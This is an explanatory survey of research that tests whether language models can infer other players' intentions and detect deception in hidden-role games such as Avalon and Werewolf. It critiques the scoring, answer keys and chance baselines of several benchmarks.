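# Testing whether language models understand other players' intentions, and what this shows about detecting deception

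## Intentions, theory of mind and the games used to test them

In hidden-role games, also called social deduction games, players secretly belong to opposing sides and have to work out from talk and actions who is on which side. Avalon and Werewolf are two of the best known. Since about 2023, researchers have had large language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, play these games against each other to find out whether a model can tell what the other players are trying to do. The games are also relevant to detecting deception, because at least one player is always hiding something. A program that could reliably detect this would have uses well beyond games.

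### The rules of Avalon and Werewolf

Don Eskridge designed Avalon, a 2012 variant of his earlier game The Resistance, for five to ten players. *INTERINTENT* (Liu, Anand and colleagues, 2024), a study of how well models understand intentions, used the five-player version, which has three good players and two evil ones. The evil players know each other and stay hidden from the good players, who know little.

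1. The players deal five character cards face down. Dized's *The Resistance*, an online rulebook, lists them as Merlin and two Loyal Servants for the good side, and the Assassin and one Minion of Mordred for the evil side. Players may lie about their cards but may never show them.
2. Everyone closes their eyes. The two evil players open theirs and see each other, and then Merlin learns who the two are. The Loyal Servants learn nothing.
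3. A leader proposes a team for the first quest. Over the five possible quests the teams have two, three, two, three and three members.
4. The players discuss the proposal, then all vote at once and in the open. A majority sends the team out. Otherwise the next player becomes leader and makes a new proposal.
5. Each member of the team secretly hands in a card that reads success or fail. Good players must play success; evil players may play either. Someone shuffles the cards and turns them over, and a single fail card sinks the quest.
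6. Evil wins when a third quest fails, or when the players vote down five proposals in a row. If three quests succeed, the Assassin names the player he takes for Merlin. According to Dized, a correct guess gives evil the victory after all.

Merlin knows both enemies from the start, but because of that last rule, she has to avoid accusing them so confidently that the Assassin can identify her. An Assassin who has learned nothing from the discussion still has a one in three chance of guessing correctly, since he knows his partner and only three other players remain.

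The cards give Loyal Servants some hard evidence, but not much. For a Loyal Servant, there are six possible evil pairs among the other four players. If two of those four go on a quest and it fails, at least one of them is evil, which rules out only one of the six pairs. If the Loyal Servant was on the two-person team herself, she knows her companion is evil, and three pairs remain. A successful quest proves nothing, because evil players can also play success. Loyal Servants have to infer the rest from votes and conversation. Some groups add more characters, such as Percival, a good player. He knows that one of two people is Merlin and the other is Morgana, an evil character, but not which is which.

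Werewolf is the same game as Mafia, which Dmitry Davidoff created in 1986 as a psychology student at Moscow State University. A few players are werewolves and know each other, while the villagers know only their own roles. At night the werewolves secretly kill a villager, and by day the survivors argue and vote to eliminate a suspect. The villagers win by removing every werewolf, and the werewolves usually win once they equal the villagers in number. In most versions, one villager, the seer, learns a player's true identity each night. Players drop out as the game goes on, unlike in Avalon, and the villagers depend even more on talk because they have no failed quests to help them narrow down the suspects.

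### Intention

Suppose Ruth, Tom, Nora, Jack and Paul play Avalon. Nora is Merlin, Ruth and Tom are Loyal Servants, Jack is the Assassin and Paul is the Minion of Mordred. Ruth leads the first quest and takes Jack with her. Jack believes that Nora distrusts him. He wants the quest to fail and the others to trust him, but he can't have both, because on a team of two Ruth would know that any fail card was his. So he decides to win trust first. He plays success and afterwards argues for sending the same pair out again with a third player.

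Jack intends to win trust. His role as Assassin did not determine that intention, since another Assassin might have made the quest fail. His desires conflicted, and his belief about Nora gave him a reason for caution but no plan. Of these, only the intention is something he has chosen and is acting on.

Kennington (2022), in *Understanding Intention for Machine Theory of Mind*, defines intention as "choice with commitment", and Liu and colleagues adopted that definition for their Avalon games. It suits a game because a commitment to act should show in what a player says and does. The phrase comes from *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990) by Cohen and Levesque, who wanted principles that could serve as both specifications for artificial agents and an approximate theory of human action. They drew on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who stressed the element of commitment. The Stanford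 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) likewise describes an intention as more than a person's strongest desire.

Cohen and Levesque made "commitment" exact by stating when an agent may give a goal up. An online introduction to their theory, *Cohen and Levesque*, sets out the steps. An agent has a persistent goal when it wants something to become true, believes that it is not true yet, and will not drop the goal before coming to believe either that it has succeeded or that success is impossible. Intending an action is then a special kind of persistent goal. In the notation that *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) reproduces, agent *x* intends action *a* when

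$$\mathrm{INTEND}(x,a) := \mathrm{P\text{-}GOAL}_x\,[\mathrm{DONE}_x(\mathrm{BEL}_x(\mathrm{HAPPENS}\ a))?;\ a]$$

In words, *x* has the persistent goal of having done *a* directly after believing that *a* was about to happen. The clause about belief excludes accidents. If Jack means to play success but picks up the wrong card, he plays fail without intending to.

The theory also distinguishes what agents intend from what they merely expect. If Jack later sabotages a quest with Tom on the team, he may foresee that the others will suspect Tom without intending that they do. This makes intentions easy to misjudge, because observers can see the consequences of a move but not the aim behind it.

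*Intention as Commitment toward Time* calls the formal definition rather complicated and reports that none of the later logics of belief, desire and intention adopted it; they treat intention as a basic notion that needs no definition. It also faults Cohen and Levesque for not analysing the other reasons an agent might abandon a goal. Such reasons come up constantly in the games. Jack may set out to defend Paul but stop halfway through the discussion because Paul has become a liability, even though defending him is still possible. The game studies have kept the short phrase and the idea behind it, but not the logic.

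Philosophers also distinguish an intention for the future, such as Jack's plan to make the third quest fail, from the intention with which someone is acting now. A researcher who asks why Jack praised Ruth's choice of team is asking about the second kind.

### Theory of mind and its orders

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others, and to use them to explain or predict what they do. The name comes from a 1978 paper by David Premack and Guy Woodruff that asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. Psychologists have since divided it into parts. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) uses a scheme with seven categories, which are beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions, knowledge, percepts (what someone can see or hear) and non-literal communication such as irony. One of the skills under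 intentions is understanding that the same action can come from different intentions. Avalon players constantly need this skill, since Ruth too might argue for sending the same pair again simply because the first quest went well.

*Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that tests of language models have studied beliefs far more than any other mental state. Kennington had complained in 2022 that work on machine theory of mind seldom focused on intention.

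The classic belief test is the story of Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The test asks where Sally will look when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because she falsely believes the marble is still there. Children generally get this right at around age four. Chen and colleagues use the story to explain the "order" of a question, which is the number of mental states one has to attribute to answer it. Asking where Sally will look is a first-order question, while asking where Anne thinks Sally will look is second-order because it involves Anne's belief about Sally's belief.

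In Avalon, a first-order question about Jack is about what he thinks or wants, such as whether he wants this quest to fail. A second-order question is about what he thinks someone else believes, or wants them to believe, such as whether he wants Ruth to take him for a Loyal Servant. Nora needs second-order reasoning to survive as Merlin, because before she speaks she has to consider what Jack will conclude about how much she knows.

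However, a question's wording can suggest more layers of reasoning than the question needs. "What does Ruth think Tom thinks the result of the vote was?" is worded as a second-order question, but everyone saw the vote, so anyone who remembers the result can answer without considering what Ruth or Tom thinks. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) reports that many questions labelled as higher-order in existing benchmarks, the standard question sets for comparing models, need much less reasoning than the label suggests. The same fourth-order question can require four steps of perspective-taking in one story and only one in another. The paper introduces a benchmark called HOPTOM, whose designers decided who knows what before writing each story so that they could verify the depth of reasoning each question needs. Across four language models that answered without special aids, average accuracy fell from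 73.5% on first-order questions to 20.0% on fourth-order ones. A high score on questions that are higher-order only in their wording is therefore weak evidence of higher-order reasoning, in games as well as in stories.

### Deception

Deception is intentionally leading someone to form or keep a belief that one thinks is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) discusses a similar definition by the philosopher Thomas Carson, which adds that the belief must actually be false. If Tom sincerely but mistakenly believes that Paul is a good player and convinces Ruth, she ends up with a false belief. Under the first definition, Tom has not deceived her, because he did not intend to give her a belief he thought was false.

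Lying is narrower than deception. On the traditional definition, a liar makes a statement he believes to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. A lie is still a lie if nobody believes it, but an attempt to deceive must succeed to count as deception. Deception also needs no false statement. The encyclopedia gives the example of Mary, whose boyfriend asks whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, but she went out with him the night before. Jack can do the same by truthfully remarking that the quest he went on succeeded, so that Ruth will conclude he is good. He can also deceive without speaking, and playing his success card was already a move of that kind. Checking his statements against the facts would not reveal either deception.

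Good players deceive too. When Nora pretends to know as little as Tom, she is trying to give Jack a false belief. Whether keeping quiet counts as deception is harder to settle. Some philosophers think preventing someone from acquiring a true belief is deception, while others answer that it only leaves the person ignorant rather than mistaken. Liu and colleagues list concealment and deception as separate categories of intention in their games, which fits the second view.

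Deception detection, correctly judging that a player or a statement is deceptive, is therefore a different task from role inference, working out which side or role a player secretly has. Someone who catches Nora feigning ignorance has detected a deception, but would be wrong to conclude that she is evil. An evil player can also say many things that are true and not meant to mislead anyone. It is disputed whether catching a deceiver requires reading intentions at all.

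### Social intelligence

Some researchers treat theory of mind as one part of social intelligence, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike described in 1920 as skill at understanding and handling people, including oneself, and at behaving sensibly towards them. Liu and colleagues start from his description and divide social intelligence into four components, following 2001 work by Silvera and others.

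Situational awareness is perceiving and understanding what is going on around you. A player who asks why somebody abstained when everybody voted lacks it. Self-regulation is guiding your own thoughts, feelings and behaviour towards a goal. If Jack has decided to win trust, he needs it to keep from attacking Ruth when she annoys him. Self-awareness is understanding your own character, feelings and motives. It would let Jack say afterwards what he had been trying to do. Theory of mind, the fourth component, is the only one specifically about what is in other people's minds.

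The division is more a convenient way to organise tests than a settled theory of the mind, and Liu and colleagues take the definition of each component from a different author. It is useful because a model can follow the state of the game and carry out its own plans while misreading the other players, and a single score for "social intelligence" would hide that.

### Why researchers use these games

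To measure how well people or programs see through each other, researchers need to know the players' real motives, which are seldom recorded in ordinary life. Avalon provides part of this information because the program that runs the game records every role, so researchers can check each accusation against the record. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026), a study of models playing repeated games of Avalon, gives this as a reason for using the game, since known roles let researchers measure the accuracy of detection precisely and study the failures systematically.

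The record also makes it possible to compare guesses with chance. An outsider who names two of the five players at random finds the evil pair one time in ten. A Loyal Servant can rule herself out, so her random guess is right one time in six.

Games are also useful tests because the players have reasons to hide what they are doing. Sally isn't trying to mislead anybody about the marble, and the story contains everything the reader needs to answer the question. Liu and colleagues point out that earlier tests usually gave models such complete contexts, whereas in their own test the model has to work out a player's intentions from speeches alone. The evidence also changes during a game. A player who seemed honest in the first round may vote oddly in the third, and everyone has to revise their opinion of her. For this reason, *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* calls the game a substantially more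 demanding test than short fixed stories.

Researchers turned to games in large part because they were dissatisfied with those stories. Michal Kosinski reported in 2023 that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, passed classic false-belief tests. In Sarıtaş and colleagues' account of the argument that followed, Kosinski held that either the tests are valid and the models have theory of mind, or the models lack it and psychologists must rethink the tests. Tomer Ullman replied that one can accept the tests and still be sceptical of a machine that passes them. Other critics suspected that models were relying on memory and shallow shortcuts, a reasonable worry because the stories are famous and models learn from enormous amounts of published text. Chen and colleagues add that the model only observes in the story-based tests they reviewed, and they recommend testing models as active participants.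 Games at least partly address both criticisms because the model has to act and each game produces a new conversation, although the rules and plenty of strategy advice are certainly in the training data.

The game's role cards show who is evil, but nothing in the game records what Jack was trying to achieve when he praised Ruth's choice of team. Researchers who want to score guesses about intentions therefore need another source of correct answers. Liu and colleagues have each model pick its intentions from a fixed list before it speaks, and treat those choices as the truth. These choices are less reliable than role cards, since a speaker can choose one aim and then say something that serves another.

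### How to score a guess

A player often has several intentions at once, and a guesser may find some of them and miss others. The usual measure for such cases is the F1 score, which combines two fractions. Precision is the share of the guesser's answers that are right. Recall is the share of the right answers that the guesser found. The formula is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

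Say a player held intentions A, B and C, and the guesser named A and D. One of the guesser's two answers is right, so precision is 1/2. The guesser found one of the three intentions, so recall is 1/3. F1 is then 0.4. Some papers multiply the score by 100, which gives 40.

The formula is more complicated than an ordinary average because a guesser can easily inflate an average by naming everything. If the list has twenty intentions and the guesser names all twenty, recall is perfect and precision is 3/20. The average of the two is 0.575, but F1 is only about 0.26. Wrong answers also lower F1, so a guesser who had named A alone would have scored 0.5, more than the one who added D. However, F1 gives no credit for a near miss. If D was "gain the leader's trust" and B was "appear loyal to the leader", the guesser had nearly understood the player but gets the same score as if D had been nonsense.

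## Asking models to name another player's intention

In the Avalon study by Liu and colleagues, other models and a few people tried to name the intentions that each speaker had picked from the fixed list. The study came out in November 2024 and used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed, so its scores are out of date. Its method is still relevant because later benchmarks also treat a model's own statement of its intention as the right answer.

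### One player's turn

GPT-3.5 played 40 games, which cost about $80, and GPT-4 played 5, which cost about $25. Liu and colleagues also tried two small open models, but Llama 2 7B could not keep to the required answer format, and Llama 3.1 8B stopped following it after a few turns of conversation.

Each round began with a summary of the earlier ones. The players then discussed the leader's proposed team, the leader could change it, and everyone voted. Each turn in the discussion had six steps. Suppose Jack, the Assassin, has to comment on a team that includes his partner Paul.

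1. Jack guesses the other players' roles and intentions, and marks each role guess as certain or unknown. This is the first-order reasoning.
2. He chooses intentions from the list, perhaps "Support your teammate by expressing that he is good" and "Express you are a loyal player".
3. He writes down private thoughts and drafts a speech to carry those intentions out.
4. He considers how the others would react to the draft, which is the second-order reasoning.
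5. He keeps his intentions or changes them, and gives his reasons.
6. He rewrites his thoughts and his speech. The other players see only this last speech.

Most of the procedure came from an Avalon program that Wang and colleagues published in 2023. The prompt for the first step includes six characters, two of them Loyal Servants, although only five players took part, so the models began their deductions from a slightly incorrect list of characters.

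Liu and colleagues created the list of intentions, starting from their own experience of the game. They had GPT-3.5 suggest more and asked people to remove the unreasonable and redundant ones. After several rounds, they had 31 intentions in seven categories: interrogation, defence, confrontation, concealment, deception, persuasion and teamwork. Eleven of these, such as asking the leader why she picked somebody, suit any player. The rest are labelled with who may use them. For example, only Merlin can pretend not to know who is evil, and only evil players can "cast suspicion on innocent players".

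### The four tasks

Liu and colleagues built one task for each of the four components of social intelligence. The first two tasks needed human judges, so five master's students in computer science each judged seven or eight games. All five judged two games in common so that the researchers could measure their agreement.

Intention selection serves as a measure of situational awareness. A judge marked a chosen intention as reasonable unless it contradicted the facts of the game, the player's role or another intention chosen at the same time. For example, a player cannot reasonably plan to claim to be both Merlin and Percival. GPT-3.5 chose reasonably 87.5% of the time and GPT-4 88.8%. Many mistakes came from forgetting parts of a long conversation or believing something another player had made up.

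These high scores mean less than they seem to, because the judges asked only whether a choice was possible, not whether it was clever. "Support team proposal" is possible in nearly every round. Liu and colleagues give no score for a player who picks at random from the options open to its role, and such a player might score fairly well.

Intention following serves as the measure of self-regulation. The judges rated from 1 to 5 how well the private thoughts and the speech carried out the chosen intentions. A player who wanted to raise doubts about someone from a failed quest got a 5 for naming the person and the reason, a 4 for hinting at "some players", a 3 for acting on the intention but getting the facts wrong, and a 2 for reciting the intention instead of acting on it. The judges rated 47.5% of GPT-3.5's responses as good and 64.8% of GPT-4's. The models did better in thought than in speech,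 which had stricter criteria. Even GPT-4 departed from its chosen intentions about 15% of the time, although what it said instead still made sense.

The judges agreed reasonably well about selection and less well about following. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.69 for selection, 0.54 for thoughts and 0.49 for speeches. For thoughts and speeches, Liu and colleagues calculated it by grouping ratings of 1 to 3 against 4 and 5. When they instead separated 5s from all lower ratings, agreement fell to 0.45 and 0.42, probably because the students had different ideas of what made a speech informative.

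Liu and colleagues used intention summarisation as a stand-in for self-awareness. A model read its own thoughts and speech from a round and picked the two or three intentions behind them. GPT-3.5 reached an F1 of 69.5 and GPT-4 reached 83.8. People who read the same material scored 75.2 on GPT-3.5's games and 83.3 on GPT-4's. The task is closer to reading comprehension than to introspection, because the model works from a written record after the game, and the thoughts in that record often spell out the intentions. In the worked example given to the human participants, the player thinks that it must "counter the team proposal", and the right answer contains the same phrase.

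The test uses intention guessing as a proxy for theory of mind. The guessing model took the place of another player in the game, read the speaker's speech without the private thoughts behind it, and picked two or three intentions for the speech. Each of the two models guessed intentions in its own games and in the other's.

| Who guessed | F1 on GPT-3.5's games | F1 on GPT-4's games |
|---|---|---|
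| GPT-3.5 | 31.7 | 24.9 |
| GPT-4 | 45.7 | 46.9 |
| People | 61.3 | 65.2 |

GPT-4 identified intentions about equally well in both models' speeches. GPT-3.5 had more trouble with GPT-4's speeches, which were longer and more nuanced, while people found those slightly easier. GPT-4 scored 16 points below people on one set of games and 18 on the other, and GPT-3.5 scored 30 and 40 points below. The 20% gap between the models and people given in the abstract does not appear in the table as a single figure.

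Liu and colleagues describe this as deducing intentions from speeches alone. They must mean without seeing the speaker's thoughts, because the guesser's prompt also contained the proposed team, earlier votes, quest results, summaries of earlier rounds and the current discussion. It also gave the guesser's own role and the information that comes with it. A guesser playing Merlin knew which players were evil and could rule out, for those players, every intention that only good players have. A Loyal Servant could not. The published scores average over all roles.

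More history did not reliably help the models. In games played by GPT-3.5, their guesses generally improved as they saw more earlier rounds. In games played by GPT-4, their scores varied from round to round, and GPT-3.5's fell noticeably. People scored about the same in every round, perhaps because they inferred the intention directly from the current speech. However, later rounds differ in more than the amount of history, since players by then have failed quests to argue about and different things to hide. There were also only five GPT-4 games, so each round's score for those games is based on few speeches. A better test would present the same speech with and without its history.

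### Is the answer key right?

Using the speaker's own choice as the right answer has an advantage over asking players afterwards what they meant, because the speaker made the choice before speaking. Liu and colleagues instructed the model to follow its choice, so the choice could influence what the model said. The speaker's choice also fits the definition of intention as choice with commitment better than an outsider's label would.

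The weak part of this test is that players often don't carry out the intentions they commit to. More than half of GPT-3.5's responses and about a third of GPT-4's failed to carry out the chosen intentions well. If Jack chooses three intentions but his speech conveys only two, a perfect reader will name those two and score 0.8 instead of 1. If his speech conveys something else entirely, the perfect reader will name that and score 0. About one in eight chosen intentions was also unreasonable, such as defending oneself against an accusation nobody made, and a guesser has to predict these too.

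Few listeners could tell apart some of the intentions on the list. Merlin can "express that you don't have any information on whom to put on the team", or can "pretend that you don't have enough information about who is evil right now", and F1 gives no credit for a close guess. Liu and colleagues also describe players as choosing two or three intentions, but their prompt asked for at least three. Guessers could name no more than three, so they could not get a full score when a speaker chose four.

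The summarisation results give a rough idea of how much these faults matter, because both tasks used the same kind of answer key. People who could read the speaker's private thoughts scored only 75 to 83, so people who had only the speech could not realistically have scored 100. Compared with that range, the human guessing scores of 61 and 65 look rather good.

The faults cannot easily explain the gap between people and models, though. When the private thoughts were removed, people's scores fell by 14 points on GPT-3.5's games and 18 on GPT-4's, while GPT-3.5's score fell by 38 points and GPT-4's by 37 on their own games. A bad answer key lowers everyone's score, but it gives no obvious reason why models should lose at least twice as much as people. More likely, both models relied on the intentions being spelled out.

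The human figures come from three master's students, who answered 200 questions about GPT-3.5's games and 100 about GPT-4's. Their scores on GPT-4's games had a standard deviation of 5 points. If the three were a random sample of similar students, a 95% confidence interval for the average student would be about 53 to 78 on GPT-4's games and about 55 to 68 on GPT-3.5's. GPT-4's scores fall below both ranges, so it probably does worse than the average student, but how much worse is uncertain. We also can't infer from three students how well experienced Avalon players would do.

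### Comparing the guesses with chance

Liu and colleagues report no chance score, but it is easy to estimate. Suppose the speaker chose *k* of *N* options and the guesser names *m* options at random. On average *mk*/*N* of the guesses will be right, and the expected F1 is

$$E[F_1] = \frac{2mk}{N(m+k)}$$

With the full list of 31 and two or three options on each side, this comes to between 0.06 and 0.10, or 6 to 10 on the table's scale. GPT-3.5's worst score was more than twice that, and GPT-4's scores were at least four times as high.

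The estimate depends on whether the models saw the whole list of 31 options. If Liu and colleagues limited it to the options open to the speaker's role, between 14 and 20 would remain, and random guessing would score between 10 and 21. GPT-3.5's 24.9 would then be barely better than chance. The paper does not make clear which list the models saw, but the full list seems more likely. The human guessers saw all 31 options, and the models' prompt told them to work from their guess of the speaker's role, which would be an odd instruction if the options already gave the role away. If the models did see a shorter list, they did worse than the human guessers on an easier task.

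Random picking is an easy baseline to beat. Suppose players choose "support team proposal" in half of all turns, each time along with two other intentions. Someone who named only that option every time, without reading a word, would score 25, as well as GPT-3.5 did on GPT-4's games. Unless we know how often players chose each intention, we can't tell how much of a model's score came from interpreting the speaker and how much from knowing what Avalon players usually do.

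Liu and colleagues give a single score for all seven categories of intention, which doesn't show which ones the guessers recognised. "Support team proposal" is easy to recognise in a speech that supports the team proposal, whereas speakers try to keep concealed intentions out of their speeches. A model could score 47 by recognising the open intentions and missing nearly all the deceptive ones. A separate score for the deceptive intentions would have been the study's most important result for anyone who wants to use intention reading to detect deception.

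### The claimed link with winning

Liu and colleagues also report that players who understand intentions better do better in the game. They tested this only for selecting and following intentions, not for guessing them, so the result is not evidence about whether guessing other players' intentions helps anyone win.

For each side in a game or round they calculated

$$r = \frac{\text{sum of the side's scores}}{\text{number of players on the side}}$$

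where every judged intention scores 1 or 0. The good side had the higher *r* in general, even when it lost, but its lead was larger when it won. Liu and colleagues concluded that good players, who start with less information, have to outperform the evil side clearly in order to win.

However, *r* is a total per player, not a success rate. If three good players choose 12 intentions between them and 9 are reasonable, their *r* is 3. If two evil players choose 5 and all are reasonable, theirs is 2.5. The good side has the higher *r* even though its success rate is 75% and the evil side's is 100%. A side can thus raise its *r* by choosing more of the intentions that the judges scored. One version of the analysis suggests that this happened. It gave credit only for responses rated exactly 3, typically those with wrong facts in them, and the good side's lead was again larger in the games it won.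 Liu and colleagues suggest that a mistaken accusation sometimes hits the right target. That is possible, but a measure of quantity alone would produce the same pattern.

The choice of intentions was a second problem. Judging all 6,316 intentions from the GPT-3.5 games would have taken too long, so Liu and colleagues kept the 16 types they considered "impactful". They looked at five games and kept an intention if it was used at least twice and the side that chose it won the round more than 70% or less than 30% of the time. The evil side won 58.6% of the quests in GPT-3.5's games, so an evil intention that had no effect and was used twice would have had roughly a 51% chance of passing, since either two wins or two losses would qualify it. The filter therefore let in a lot of noise, and it selected the evidence by the outcome that the evidence was meant to explain.

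The good side won only 18% of GPT-3.5's games, about seven of the 40, so there were few wins to explain. The association may be real, but this analysis is too weak to establish it.

### A cleaner key, and newer models

No published study appears to have rerun these Avalon tests on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest successor is *ToMATO* (Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that also has models state their intentions before they speak. In each conversation, Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, plays two characters with private goals and different personalities. One character might try to persuade the other, for example.

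Before each line, the model had to complete a thought in brackets. Shinoda and colleagues began the thought with "I will" to obtain an intention, or "I think that he/she will" to obtain a second-order thought. The other character never saw these thoughts. The researchers then used each thought as the right answer to a four-option question, and took the three wrong options from the same character's thoughts at other moments in the conversation. A reader therefore has to work out what the character intended at that point, because a general idea of the character isn't enough. The full benchmark has about 5,400 questions on beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions and knowledge.

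Shinoda and colleagues checked the answer key, which Liu and colleagues had not done. They kept a question only if most of the human annotators and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, agreed that the right option was right and the wrong ones wrong. This removes cases in which a character thought one thing and said another. It probably also removes questions about intentions that a speaker hid successfully, which makes the test easier. The filter may favour GPT-4o mini, because that model helped to choose the questions. Shinoda and colleagues warn that comparisons between Llama models and others are unfair because a Llama model wrote the key.

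Gong, Li and colleagues later ran the benchmark on stronger models in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026). The table gives the percentage of intention questions answered correctly. Random guessing would score 25%, and picking the option that shares the most words with the question scores about 35%.

| Who answered | What a character intends | What one character thinks the other intends | Tested by |
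|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.6 | 49.4 | Shinoda and colleagues |
| GPT-4o mini | 80.1 | 64.9 | Shinoda and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6 | 69.6 | Shinoda and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 85.9 | 74.4 | Gong and colleagues |
| o3 | 85.9 | 72.0 | Gong and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.2 | 71.3 | Gong and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.7 | 67.2 | Gong and colleagues |
| People | 96.9 | 93.8 | Shinoda and colleagues |

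Models became much better at naming a stated intention after GPT-3.5, at least in conversations where the intention is clear, but they remained well behind people on second-order questions. Each human figure is based on only 32 questions, so 96.9% means one mistake.

The hardest questions were about misunderstandings. Shinoda and colleagues selected cases in which one character had misread the other and asked what the first character believed. When the character had misread an intention, GPT-4o mini answered 47.4% of the questions correctly and Llama 3.1 70B answered 53.6%, compared with 78.1% for people. These questions are the closest in the benchmark to successful deception, because the reader has to distinguish what one character intends from what the other thinks they intend.

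OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This approach has brought large gains in mathematics, but Gong and colleagues found that it didn't help on this benchmark. Whenever they compared an ordinary model with a reasoning model from the same family, the ordinary model scored higher across the five kinds of mental state combined. Making OpenAI's reasoning models think for longer made almost no difference. However, Gong and colleagues limited answers to 2,048 tokens, or word fragments, wherever a model allowed it, which may have cut some of the longer reasoning short.

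They also found a weakness in multiple-choice tests generally. On a different benchmark, made up of stories with nested beliefs, DeepSeek-R1 did markedly better when they removed the answer options. Its written reasoning showed that it had been comparing the options to find the best fit without first working out an answer from the story. A model choosing from a list of 31 intentions could take the same shortcut.

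The most recent scores come from *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which used 1,396 of the benchmark's questions and didn't report intentions separately. GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 OpenAI model, answered 81.9% correctly, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 66.8%. Jev, a model that assigns a probability to each supplied option and picks one instead of writing text, scored highest at 83.6%. Shinoda and colleagues' human participants averaged 87.3% on the whole benchmark.

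Progress seems to have levelled off in these results, but Chung and colleagues' score of 81.6% for GPT-3.5 is hard to believe, since the model scored 55.8% in the original study. The choice of questions is unlikely to account for the 26-point difference, because GPT-4o mini's score changed by less than two points between the two studies. Until someone explains the difference, these results are weak evidence of how new models compare with old ones.

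### Other sources for the right answer

A different remedy is to ask people. *InMind* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) recorded 30 six-player games of Avalon between experienced human players, who talked over voice chat in Mandarin. One player took notes every round on what he thought of the others and what he planned to do next, such as accusing someone to test the reaction. The researchers blanked out the players' names in the notes and asked 11 models to fill them in, using the record of the game up to that point.

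DeepSeek-R1 did best, with 50.3% correct, and GPT-4o got 44.0%. A random pick from six players would be right about one time in six. Adding the notes from the previous round changed the results by less than four percentage points in either direction, so the models hardly used the player's earlier thinking to follow his later thinking.

In a related task, the models filled in missing names in the comments that the player wrote after the game. They did well when they could read his notes from each round, and much worse when they couldn't. Three human experts did well with or without the notes. The same pattern appeared in the games of Liu and colleagues, where models could find an intention in somebody's private thoughts but struggled to recover it from public behaviour. This result is useful confirmation because the thoughts here came from a person who was trying to win.

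Human notes are also an imperfect answer key. One person wrote them all, guided by expert annotators. Shinoda and colleagues had avoided human self-reports partly because people do not always report their own thoughts accurately. Filling in a name is also an easier and narrower task than describing what someone intends.

In *Triadic Werewolf*, Mittal (2026) asked models to report their own deception. After every public statement in a game of Werewolf, the speaker reported whether the statement was deceptive and in what way, while the other players rated how suspicious it sounded. The games produced 3,992 self-reports. Unlike the intentions in the Avalon study, these reports came after the speech and could not have shaped it, so they record how a model classified its own words, which may differ from why it produced them.

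Mittal's main argument is that a model can do well in a two-sided game without considering the other players' aims. If players who hesitate are usually werewolves, it can simply vote out whoever hesitates. To separate spotting such cues from understanding aims, Mittal added a Jester, who wins only if the others vote him out and therefore tries to look guilty. In games between copies of GPT-4.1, the villagers won 35% of the time with the Jester present, and won all 11 games in which an ordinary villager took his place.

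Some of that drop would occur however well the villagers reasoned, because a player who wins by being voted out would take some victories from them. The werewolves' behaviour is better evidence. They know who their partners are, so they can tell that a suspicious outsider is not a werewolf and might be the Jester. Yet GPT-4.1's werewolves helped vote the Jester out on the first day in 60 to 70% of the main games, and immediately lost as a result.

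The objection applies to intention guessing too, since a model can match the words "I support this team" to the option "support team proposal" without considering why anyone would say them. Test designers can get around this by fixing the other party's intention and then planting misleading signs of it. *Self-Driving Negotiator* (2026) does so in simulated traffic, where a model has to infer what another agent will do and choose a manoeuvre. In one scenario, the agent appears to give way, then does the opposite once the model acts on that signal. When the designers added such feints, DeepSeek-V3.2's score fell from 0.90 to 0.60, and the score of Qwen3-30B, a smaller model, fell from 0.90 to 0.40. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed near 1.00, apparently because it waited until the other agent had committed itself.

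## Fixed questions about what players know, believe and want

Speakers' own accounts of their intentions are an unreliable basis for scoring a model's answers, but some questions about what people think can be scored without them. If Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is out of the room, we can infer that Sally thinks it is still where she left it. Test designers can write such a situation, or stop a game at a chosen moment, and ask questions whose answers follow from who has seen what.

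### False-belief stories and FANToM

In 2023 Ullman showed that small changes to classic false-belief stories could make models answer wrongly, which supported the suspicion that they rely on shortcuts. In one story he made a mislabelled bag transparent, so the character could see what was inside, but GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed the label.

Part of the problem is leakage. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Sally-Anne* that models can pass story tests because the questions, or others much like them, were in the training data. New stories help only if they don't repeat the old clues. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) point out in *SimpleToM* that many computer-generated stories contain phrases such as "unknown to Amy", which direct the reader's attention to the relevant fact. A model that has learned to link this phrase with an out-of-date belief can answer correctly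 without working out what Amy could see. The explicit wording also makes some stories absurd, such as one in which a man showing a documentary with a projector does not notice a power cut.

*FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) replaced the stories with conversations in which some characters lack information that others have. Suppose Ruth leaves the room, Nora tells Tom the name of her dog, and Ruth comes back. A model might be asked what Ruth thinks the dog is called, who knows its name, and whether Ruth could answer a question about it. All three questions require inferring that Ruth didn't hear the name, so a model that gets one right and another wrong has probably not made that inference.

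The scoring is strict for the same reason. A model gets credit for a type of question only if it answers every question of that type about a story correctly, as *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) explains. A model with an independent 80% chance on each of five questions would get all five right only 33% of the time. Kim and colleagues found that models from 2023 did significantly worse than people, even after extra training or with prompts to reason step by step.

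### Where newer models stand

*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes the evidence as mixed and notes that the growing number of evaluations has not produced agreement.

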